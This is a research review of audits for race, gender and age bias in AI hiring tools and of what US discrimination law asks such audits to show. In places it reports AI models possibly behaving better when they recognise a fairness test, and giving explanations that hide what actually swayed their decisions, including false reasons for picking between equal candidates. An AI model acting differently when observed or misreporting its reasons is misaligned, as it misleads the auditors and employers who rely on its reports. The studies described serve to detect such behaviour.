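GPT-3.5 is the only older model in this account, and other tests of it have had conflicting results. An, Huang and colleagues summarize their *PNAS Nexus* study in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They made about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, experience, education and skills, and asked five models to score them from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men, the opposite of the gender gap that Gao and colleagues found.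 OpenAI released several versions under that name, so the two teams may have tested different ones. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of a single version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

The supposedly new pattern of favoring women and minorities already existed in at least one other model from GPT-3.5's generation. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2023 audit by Tamkin and colleagues that found it.

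An and colleagues report that most of the five models they tested gave Black men lower scores than white men with the same qualifications. Four of the five were from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so later models did not all favor Black applicants either.

Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also show why tests of race alone can mislead. Compared with white men, the model scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If the four groups are the same size, Black applicants score only about 0.07 points below white applicants on average, even though Black women score 0.68 points above Black men. An auditor who tested race using only women's names would conclude that the model slightly favored Black applicants, while one who used only men's names would conclude that it favored white applicants.

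The evidence for a move toward neutrality comes mainly from three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Other companies' models don't show the same trend. GLM 5.1, released in April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, yet the smaller model had a gap of 3.01 points and the larger one 0.16.

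No experiment has tested the alignment explanation in these audits. The fourteen models differ in size, training text and developer as well as in alignment, and any of these could affect how they respond to names. A direct test would compare the same model before and after alignment training, using the same applications and prompt. An and colleagues also suspect overcorrection, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggest that post-training may explain the slight advantage they found for women and non-white candidates. The agreement among these teams isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

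The set-up was also narrow. The prompts gave the employer, job title, location and date of each ad, but no list of duties or requirements. The models had to answer in one word, and Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in those that offered it. The names came from famous studies that may well be in the models' training text. Under these conditions, none of the thirteen later models significantly favored white names, and none of the twelve with gender results significantly favored men.

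### Adding a real company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks showed how much the conditions matter by adding details to a simple prompt while using the same résumés. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names. Every prompt in the main comparison included one of four instructions not to discriminate, such as a reminder of the law, and the results are averages over the four.

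Four open-weight models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less with the simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When the company was Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Results also shifted in favor of women over men, though usually by less.

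Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (For that condition, Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) An auditor who tested only the simple prompt, or only the version with reasoning, could have approved a system that showed a large gap once the employer added that limit.

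Meta's description of its culture included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favor minority applicants. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, gaps of similar size remained. They kept the instructions not to discriminate, however, so the main results can't show whether the models would have favored the same groups without those instructions.

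The gaps also appeared when a college, rather than a name, signaled race. Karvonen and Marks added a line to résumés about an alumni technology network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the applicants from the historically Black colleges. This could reflect some other difference between the colleges, so they edited the models' internal calculations to see whether race was involved.

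As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates the two. They then replaced v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, v′ · u equals b for every applicant, so that direction no longer carries any information about race. The researchers had found the direction using names and explicit statements of race in a separate set of invented scenarios, but the edit also greatly reduced the gap between the colleges. That is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race. It isn't conclusive, because the same direction could carry information about class or anything else that differed between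 the two sets of texts.

The edit brought the gaps in the open-weight models below 2.5 points. An employer can make such an edit only with access to a model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't normally give.

### Bias in a summary

Some employers use a language model to summarize applications for a recruiter or another model to read. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a candidate's name affects the summary. They gave 1,073 fictional résumés names from eight groups (two genders in each of four racial or ethnic groups) and had four models write nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

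The factual sentences and the average tone stayed largely the same whichever name was on the résumé. Most of the differences were in the fourth sentence, and large ones were rare. In one example, Llama's summary of a candidate for chief executive included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name. Under a Black man's name, the summary listed staff management among the candidate's strengths, which made the candidate sound more like someone who had already done the job.

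Two models then rated each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Nghiem and colleagues measured how often a change of name moved a candidate across a cut-off of 6. If k of the eight versions reach the cut-off, the share of pairs with different results is k(8 − k)/28. With three versions above the cut-off, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs differ. For summaries written by the model Gemma, the average rates were:

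| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The judges showed consistent differences between racial groups when they read the résumés, but these mostly disappeared when they read only the fourth sentence. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as a change from directional bias to instability. It may have happened partly because the instructions for the summaries required neutral pronouns and 99.6 percent of the summaries left out the first name, so the judges usually had no name to react to.

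The instability would matter most to an employer who forwarded only the evaluation. One judge's decisions changed slightly less often when it read the whole summary than when it read the résumé, while the other's changed slightly more often. The fourth sentence still had some influence in the most extreme cases. Among the tenth of candidates whose evaluations varied most, ratings differed by at least two points for 15.2 percent when the judge read the whole summary and for 7.2 percent when it read the résumé.

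Most of these candidates would have had unstable results even if their names had not been changed. Nghiem and colleagues ran each version twice, and 72 to 88 percent of the cases with a large difference between names also had a large difference between two runs under the same name. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would have been only about 20 percent. But in seven of the eight combinations of model and measure, swapping names between racial groups was more likely to cause a large difference than swapping names within one group. Names therefore seem to have some effect of their own, mainly on evaluations that were already unstable. An employer could find many of these cases by running each application twice and having a person review those with different results.

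### Whether models recognize a bias test

A model that recognizes a fairness test might behave better during the test than in use. Lukk provides some evidence for this in *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which Vohra and Ravikiran discuss. Lukk asked models to allocate charitable aid, and disparities were several times larger when the purpose of the test was harder to recognize.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026 for the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage. The models usually recognized the test when the applications differed only in race, but rarely when qualifications varied too. A strong hidden bias should have appeared in this disguised version, but none of the 36 planned comparisons across the three fields was significant after correction.

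As a positive control, the researchers planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 places or less from zero. The study is therefore evidence against a large hidden bias in those five models, but it could have missed a small one.

Measuring whether models recognize a fairness test is also difficult. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised requests. They also chose it for 74 percent of similar requests in which the applicants' race and gender didn't vary. Seeing the option on the list seems to have prompted the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, the rates fell to 2 percent for the disguised requests and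 5 percent for the others.

When a model sees one application at a time, recognizing the test is unlikely to explain a lack of bias. The five models never described an application shown on its own as a fairness test when they had no list of options to choose from. Older models may differ, and a description given afterward in a new conversation can't establish what influenced the original decision.

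### Whether the stated reasons reveal the influence

Searching a language model's explanations for mentions of race or gender can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a second model's review to check explanations from models they already knew had a gap, and found none that mentioned either one. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name did. Its reasoning never cited race or gender, even though it was produced in a mode designed for difficult problems.

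Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated method to find biases that models don't mention when explaining their decisions. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes features that might affect a decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its decisions, and McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions favor one version. The method reports a feature as an unstated bias if its effect is statistically significant but the explanations cite it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

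In one test of seven models on applications for a software engineering job, five models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names or similar signals, in each case by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favored candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, though the job description didn't mention languages.

An example from their test on loan applications shows how an explanation can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected another with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. The rejection described the applicant's debts as too high for their income, while the approval described the same debts as acceptable given the applicant's good credit. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

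The reverse mistake is also possible, since a model can mention race without being influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds, and it mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's heritage and called it irrelevant. The method counts even a dismissal as stating the feature, so it would not report an unstated bias in such cases even if the feature affected the decision. A lower number of reported biases for Grok is therefore not evidence that it is fairer.

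To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases and hide them. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. Its individual results are less certain, because language models wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended feature, and because about a third of the reported effects have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. Still, across hiring, loans and university admissions, every unstated gender effect favored women and every unstated racial effect favored minorities, though many of these results come from different versions of the same test.

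An auditor can use a model's explanations to decide what to test, but the explanations can't replace the paired test, because whether they mention race doesn't establish whether race influenced the result.

### Comparing the audits

The table includes four audits from earlier sections. Unless it says otherwise, gaps in yes-or-no decisions are in percentage points.

| Audit | System | Signal | Task | Size and direction of the gap |
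|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Names | Select the top 10% by similarity | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests; men's in 51.9% |
| An and colleagues | 5 language models | Names | Score from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo: women 0.45 points above men; Black men 0.30 below white men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Several language models | Names and matching details | Rate from 1 to 5 | Slightly higher for women and non-white candidates |
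| Karvonen and Marks | Open and commercial language models | Names, colleges | Yes or no, with company details | Up to 12 points in favor of Black applicants and women |
| Rozado | 22 language models | Names | Choose one of two | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 language models | Names | One-word yes or no | Race: 2.12 points for white names to 3.01 for Black names. Gender: 1.92 for men to 5.80 for women |
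| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 language models | Names, pronouns, other details | Yes or no, with reasons | About 3 to 5 points for women and Black-sounding names, in five models each |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 4 language models | Names | Summarize, then rate | Little or no consistent direction from the evaluative sentence; 8.8–10.2% of decisions changed |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | 2 language models, 2 models that write no text | Names, explicit labels | Score from 0 to 100 | JEV: 0.12 points for "Gender: Female"; no significant effects in the two GPT models |
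| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 language models | Names | Rate, decide or rank | No significant gap after correction |

Some of the disagreement comes from tests reporting gaps in different units. A gap of 0.3 or 0.4 points out of 100 seems much smaller than one of 2 percentage points, but they can have similar effects. An and colleagues estimated how GPT-3.5 Turbo's score gaps would affect candidates if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80. Black women's chances of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. Those differences are about as large as many of the gaps in yes-or-no tests.

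The most useful evidence on why the tests disagree comes from studies that changed one thing and kept the others fixed. Gao and colleagues changed the model but kept the same prompt and applicants, and the racial gap varied by more than 5 points from one model to another. Karvonen and Marks changed the context, and the gap in one model grew by about 9 points.

The task affects the measured bias in some models but not in others. The models Rozado tested preferred women when choosing between two candidates, but gave men and women nearly equal ratings when scoring them separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference between rating and ranking in newer models, although they allowed ties and Rozado did not. They also cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favored some groups when comparing candidates for a job but penalized the same groups when recommending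 salaries for one person at a time.

The choice of signal can even reverse a result, as it did when Wilson and Caliskan matched names by how common they were. Using a nameless résumé as the baseline can also mislead, as it could with JEV and Laya. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored named résumés lower than nameless ones and others scored them higher, sometimes for every group at once. For example, the model listed as Gemini-fast gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name.

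The evidence on whether bias varies by occupation is mixed. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested favored women in engineering and some sales jobs, which doesn't match the share of women who work in those fields. An and colleagues report that the advantage for women and the penalty for Black men held in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues used only a software engineering job, so their hiring results can't answer this question.

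### Which general statements the evidence supports

Many language models have given different results for applications that were identical except for the name. Tests of language models since 2024 have found an advantage for women more often than for men. That pattern appears in scores, yes-or-no decisions and choices between two candidates. It doesn't extend to embedding models, some of which favor men.

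Most of the significant racial gaps in recent yes-or-no tests favored Black applicants, but An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in several models from 2024. Most of these studies used distinctively Black American names, so they provide little evidence about Black applicants with other names or about people in other countries.

The evidence doesn't support the claims that AI prefers white applicants 85 percent of the time, that bias in hiring software has reversed, or that current models are generally unbiased. The results for the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested come closest to supporting the last claim, but the researchers used minimal prompts and mostly switched off reasoning. Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can pass a test with a minimal prompt but produce a gap when the prompt describes a real company.

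The audits in the table used prompts and scoring rules that researchers wrote, and tested models chosen for their popularity or availability. Describing the results as "AI hiring bias" also suggests that they apply to the products employers use. We can't estimate what share of real applicants face a preference for women from the number of models that show one. We would need to know which models employers use, with which instructions, and for how many applications.

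## What the test misses in the real applicant pool

In 2014, Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). People familiar with the project told Reuters that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

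A name swap could have missed all of this, since both copies of the chess captain's résumé would still have contained the word "women's". Varying the club, as with the women's engineering society, would have exposed the penalty for "women's", but few auditors would think to test "executed".

Amazon edited the software to ignore the penalized terms it knew about. By early 2017, the company had abandoned the tool because it couldn't be sure the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The story relies on unnamed insiders and gives no scores, so we don't know how much the penalties lowered women's scores.

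### 801 applications to teach in Texas

Gaebler and colleagues ran a paired test and also measured outcomes in the real applicant pool, which allows a comparison of the two methods. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of these applicants, 67 percent were women, 45 percent were Black, 39 percent were white and 10 percent were Hispanic. The researchers judged race and gender from the videos because they had no self-reported data.

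They first asked GPT-3.5 to rate the real applications from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios at three cut-offs. With a cut-off of 5, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and men and women were about level. With a cut-off of 3, all the groups were necessarily about level, because only about 5 percent of applicants scored lower. The estimates were imprecise, so the racial gap may have changed direction by chance.

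The paired test used eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, or 6,408 in all. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all now old, rated these applications. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models.

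Gaebler and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interviews, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, to check whether the model was matching teachers to a diverse student body. The same pattern appeared each time.

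At the cut-off of 4, then, white applicants did better in the real pool, even though the same model preferred minority names in the paired test. Both results can be correct, because the gap between two groups' average ratings has two parts:

gap in the pool = effect of the name + effect of everything else in the application

Suppose Black applicants average 4.00 and white applicants average 4.10, and the Black applicants' average falls to 3.95 when the auditor puts white names on their files. Their original names were therefore helping them by 0.05 points, while the rest of their files put them 0.15 points behind, for an overall gap of 0.10. A name swap measures only the 0.05. The 0.15 might come from real differences in teaching experience, from a penalty like Amazon's, or from both, and neither method can tell these apart.

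### What remains after the names are gone

Gaebler and colleagues also removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the real applications and had the model rate them again. The impact ratios barely changed. Even when blinding removes the effect of the name, the rest of the application still affects the ratings.

An employer could hide applicants' names from its hiring software, pay for an audit that swaps the names on résumés, and publish a perfect result, yet still interview almost the same people as before.

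Blinding doesn't fully hide race or gender either. The researchers converted the redacted applications into embeddings and trained a simple classifier on half of them. It predicted race and gender quite accurately for the other half, though less accurately than from the full applications. An applicant may, for example, have held a job that mostly women do or speak a dialect associated with one race. The result shows that the redacted applications still contain information about race and gender. It is weaker evidence that a hiring model uses that information, because the researchers trained the classifier on race and gender labels, while the hiring model was not instructed to infer either.

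*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a deployed system, covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of the employers used the vendor pymetrics. Its system has no names to remove, because it assesses applicants through online games that measure things like processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random players. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees.

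Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people. The impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above the usual US warning line of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants at 10.6 percent of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. These gaps existed even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. A name-swap test would not detect them, and neither would an impact ratio that combined every employer.

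Impact ratios are also limited, because they can only be calculated for applicants whose group is known. About 60 percent of the people in the pymetrics records had not given their race. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor assigns the group. The table compares what the two methods can detect.

| Problem | Does a name swap detect it? | Does an impact ratio detect it? |
|---|---|---|
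| The software deducts points for Black names | Yes, with enough pairs | Not if Black applicants have stronger files that hide the penalty |
| The software deducts points for the word "women's" | No, because both copies contain it | Perhaps, but without identifying the cause |
| Earlier employers turned Black applicants away, so they have less experience | No, because both copies list the same experience | Perhaps, but without identifying the cause |
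| The software picks people at random | No | No |

### Equal treatment after an unequal start

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) provides terms for the problem that earlier employers create. The paper defines direct discrimination as different treatment of the kind that a name swap measures. Systemic discrimination is a gap between equally qualified people that arises because decisions made elsewhere or at another time have changed what the decision-maker sees. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

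Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people of identical ability apply for their first jobs, and employers hire 60 of the white and 40 of the Black applicants. Two years later, all 200 apply for a better job. Software gives everyone 70 points, adds 10 for work experience, and shortlists anyone with at least 75. It therefore shortlists the 60 white and 40 Black applicants who were hired before, an impact ratio of 0.67. The software treats equal résumés equally, since changing the names would change nobody's score, but its shortlist reproduces the earlier inequality exactly.

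Bohren and colleagues designed an experiment called an iterated audit to measure both kinds of discrimination. It uses three sets of résumés, shown here with scores from the example:

| Set | Names | Share with experience | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 60%, as for white applicants | 76 |
| B | Black | 60%, as for white applicants | 76 |
| C | Black | 40%, as for Black applicants | 74 |

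The difference between A and B is direct discrimination, which is zero here, and an ordinary correspondence study would measure only that. The difference between B and C is systemic discrimination, which is two points here. It comes from comparing the résumés Black applicants have with the ones they would have had if the first employers had treated everyone alike.

When Bohren and colleagues ran this experiment with real hiring managers, they based the work experience on an earlier field study, in which Black applicants got less far than equally qualified white ones. The managers rated how likely they would be to hire each applicant. The effect of the name alone was small and not statistically significant, but set C scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The managers gave lower ratings to the résumés with less experience even though the researchers had told them how earlier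 discrimination had produced the difference.

The version Bohren and colleagues published in 2025 reports two field experiments. In one, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which kept Black applicants from getting the experience that later employers rewarded. In the other, recommendation letters were worded differently for men and women, which led to a gender gap in hiring for science and technology jobs.

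An auditor could run the same three sets through hiring software. It is difficult to find out what the applicants' histories would have been without discrimination, which requires evidence from outside the software. The auditor also has to decide who counts as equally qualified, because total discrimination in the example is two points if qualification means ability before the first job and zero if it means experience.

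The answer partly depends on what the first job taught people. If two years in it taught nothing useful, the software underrates the 60 Black applicants who missed out, and the employer loses good candidates. If the work made people better at the next job, the software has picked the better candidates, but the disadvantage still began with someone else's discrimination. Whether the second employer should make up for that is the same question as in the dispute over career gaps.

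### Whether the software picks the better candidate

Software that ranked applicants by the length of their résumés would pass every name swap, because a paired test holds qualifications fixed.

Castleman and colleagues tested whether models respond sensibly to qualifications, using pairs of résumés in which the better candidate had every qualification the other had and at least one more. They collected 186 job ads, listed each ad's required and preferred qualifications, and had a language model write a résumé for each ad that met exactly the requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Nine models chose between the two candidates in each pair or declared a tie.

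The table shows how often five of the models chose the better candidate for a software engineering job, and how often they declared a tie when the candidates were equally qualified. The ranges cover résumés written by two different models.

| Model | Better by one qualification | Better by three | Tie between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
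| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B appears no better than chance when the candidates differ by one qualification, but 94 percent of its errors were ties, and it rarely chose the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B tied less often but chose the weaker candidate in roughly 18 percent of all unequal pairs. That error is worse than a tie because an employer might send ties to a person for review, but would have no reason to recheck a confident wrong choice.

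These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger, newer ones generally did better. But when only one qualification separated two candidates, even the best of them failed to pick the stronger candidate about one time in ten. Such small differences matter most when hundreds of similar people apply for one job.

When two candidates were equally qualified, some models' responses described them as equal but still gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting when both résumés had the same format. When the researchers did not allow ties, models generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly the same rate. Castleman and colleagues conclude that a model can be "valid yet unfair, or consistent yet invalid." For example, a model could be good at picking the more qualified candidate and still favor some groups when candidates are equally qualified.

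The test probably overstates how well the models choose. When the researchers started from anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Real candidates also seldom differ so neatly, since one usually has more experience and the other a better degree. The test also counts whoever fits the job ad better as the better candidate. If the ad lists a degree that has nothing to do with the work, a model that follows the ad perfectly will score well and still choose the wrong people.

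### What recruiters do with a recommendation

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If recruiters corrected the software's biases, a gap found in a paired test might not affect real applicants.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct biased AI recommendations. They recruited 528 people online and gave each four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one racial group. Each participant did this four times,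 the first time with no recommendations. The other three times, they saw recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had made one set neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased.

For high-status jobs, participants chose more white candidates 49 percent of the time when they had no recommendations. That share was 75 percent when the recommendations favored white candidates 74 percent of the time, and 25 percent when they did so 26 percent of the time. Participants resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. They favored white candidates in 90 percent of choices when the system recommended only white candidates, and in 9 percent when it recommended no white candidates.

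Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by some of them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing seemed to shift choices by about 13 percent toward candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Recruiters may be harder to sway than these participants, most of whom had little or no hiring experience and nothing at stake. The four qualified résumés were equally good, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter who could see that the software had passed over a stronger candidate would have a reason to disagree with it. But many applicants near a cut-off are similar, and they are the people whose outcomes a small bias in the software can change.

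Human review also helps only the applicants a person reviews. Positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for anyone to read them all, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection.

### The same bias at many employers

Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely among large companies, so an applicant who faced it at one firm could try another. That protection weakens if the firms use software with the same biases. An auditor who tests only one system can't tell whether other firms' software shares its biases, however many résumé pairs the test includes.

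*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gave the same hiring choices to ten open-weight models from different companies. Each choice was between two short profiles for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations. The researchers varied one profile's name to signal race and gender and its graduation date to signal age. They tested each model as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training.

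After post-training, all ten models favored younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The bias against older candidates had grown in eight of the ten. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6 percent of candidates and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 percent. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

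Most of the overall increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, not from shared bias. Each candidate also faced the same single rival in all ten models, so a weak candidate with a strong rival would rightly lose in all ten. The 17.3 percent therefore does not estimate how many people would be shut out of work. The age gap is better evidence of a problem, because the older and younger versions of each candidate had the same record and the same rival. However, an earlier graduation date with the same jobs can make a career look slower, and the models may have reacted to that.

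In pymetrics' records of real applicants, 10 percent of those who applied to four positions were rejected by the software for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8 percent, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3 percent (0.418⁴) would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten. This happens partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can affect every application in that time.

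One would expect some agreement among human employers too, since they would also tend to reject the weakest candidates. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this in the data from Kline and colleagues and found that employers' decisions were close to independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left employers few weak candidates to agree on. So the comparison can't establish how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

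The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the problem was finding the right employers. In a simulation where people applied to positions like those they had already chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below one in a thousand. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

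An auditor could check for shared bias by sending the same counterfactual pairs to several systems and counting how often every system rejects one version while at least one accepts the other. Employers seldom have access to their competitors' software, so Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run these audits.

### What a positive result leaves open

An auditor who finds a reliable gap between men's and women's names knows that the software responds to those names, but usually not why. Bone and colleagues could partly trace the age bias because one developer, AllenAI, had released copies of its Olmo model from different stages of training. The bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That stage also improved the model's use of qualifications the most, so skipping it would make the model worse at judging candidates. Most companies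 don't release such copies, and even with them the researchers couldn't identify which examples were responsible.

The gap in interview rates can also differ from the gap a test finds in the software's recommendations. Suppose that software recommends 42 percent of men and 40 percent of equally qualified women, and that recruiters interview 60 percent of the people it recommends and 10 percent of the rest. Men then have a 31 percent chance of an interview and women a 30 percent chance, a gap of one point instead of two. If recruiters interviewed everyone the software recommended and nobody else, the gap would remain two points. An auditor who tests only the software cannot tell which case is closer to what recruiters do.

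The auditor also cannot tell who lost a job because of bias. The candidates in the test are usually invented or altered, and a real applicant who missed the shortlist might have been turned down at the interview anyway. If the software's output varies between runs, it may be impossible to identify even who lost a place on the shortlist. Suppose the software shortlists 40 of 100 women and would have shortlisted 50 of them under men's names. The group lost ten places to bias, but nobody can tell which of the 60 rejected women would have had them.

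Bommasani and colleagues face the same limit with real applicants. They estimate that if every racial group had been recommended at the rate of the most successful one in the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. The estimate counts the lost recommendations but doesn't identify who lost them or how many would have been hired.

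## What discrimination law asks an audit to show

Under US employment law, a rejected applicant can challenge hiring software with two main claims, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which call for different evidence. An applicant can bring either or both under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The same is true under the separate laws that cover disability and, for people 40 and older, age.

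### Who has to prove what

In a disparate treatment case, the applicant has to prove intent. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from a lawsuit against the software company Workday, a complaint must allege that the applicant belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and suffered an adverse decision. It must also allege that similar people outside the group were treated better, or that other circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer can answer with a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant then has to show that this reason is a pretext.

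A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The applicant has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by pointing to an alternative that serves the employer as well and does less harm, but that the employer has refused to adopt. Employers can defend against age claims more easily, because they need only show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

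A paired test bears mainly on disparate treatment, because it supplies an equally qualified person from another group for comparison, whom a real applicant can rarely find. Selection rates measure what happened to real applicants, so they are mainly relevant to disparate impact. Paired tests can also help show causation in a disparate impact case. If software rejects most Black applicants, an auditor can change the name, the college and the career gap one at a time to find out which of them lowers the score.

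The requirement of an adverse decision also affects which measurement matters. Someone suing over a name penalty needs evidence that the software would probably have advanced their own application under another name, so the flip rate near the cut-off is more useful than the average score.

### Whether a name effect is enough without intent

Suppose an audit finds that software gives lower scores to résumés with Black names, and that nobody at the company planned this. US courts have not settled whether that is disparate treatment.

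The best argument that paired tests are relevant to discrimination law comes from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Supreme Court held that an employer violates Title VII if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision. A paired test checks for almost the same thing in software. The employer's motive need not be hostile. In *Manhart* (1978), the court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average.

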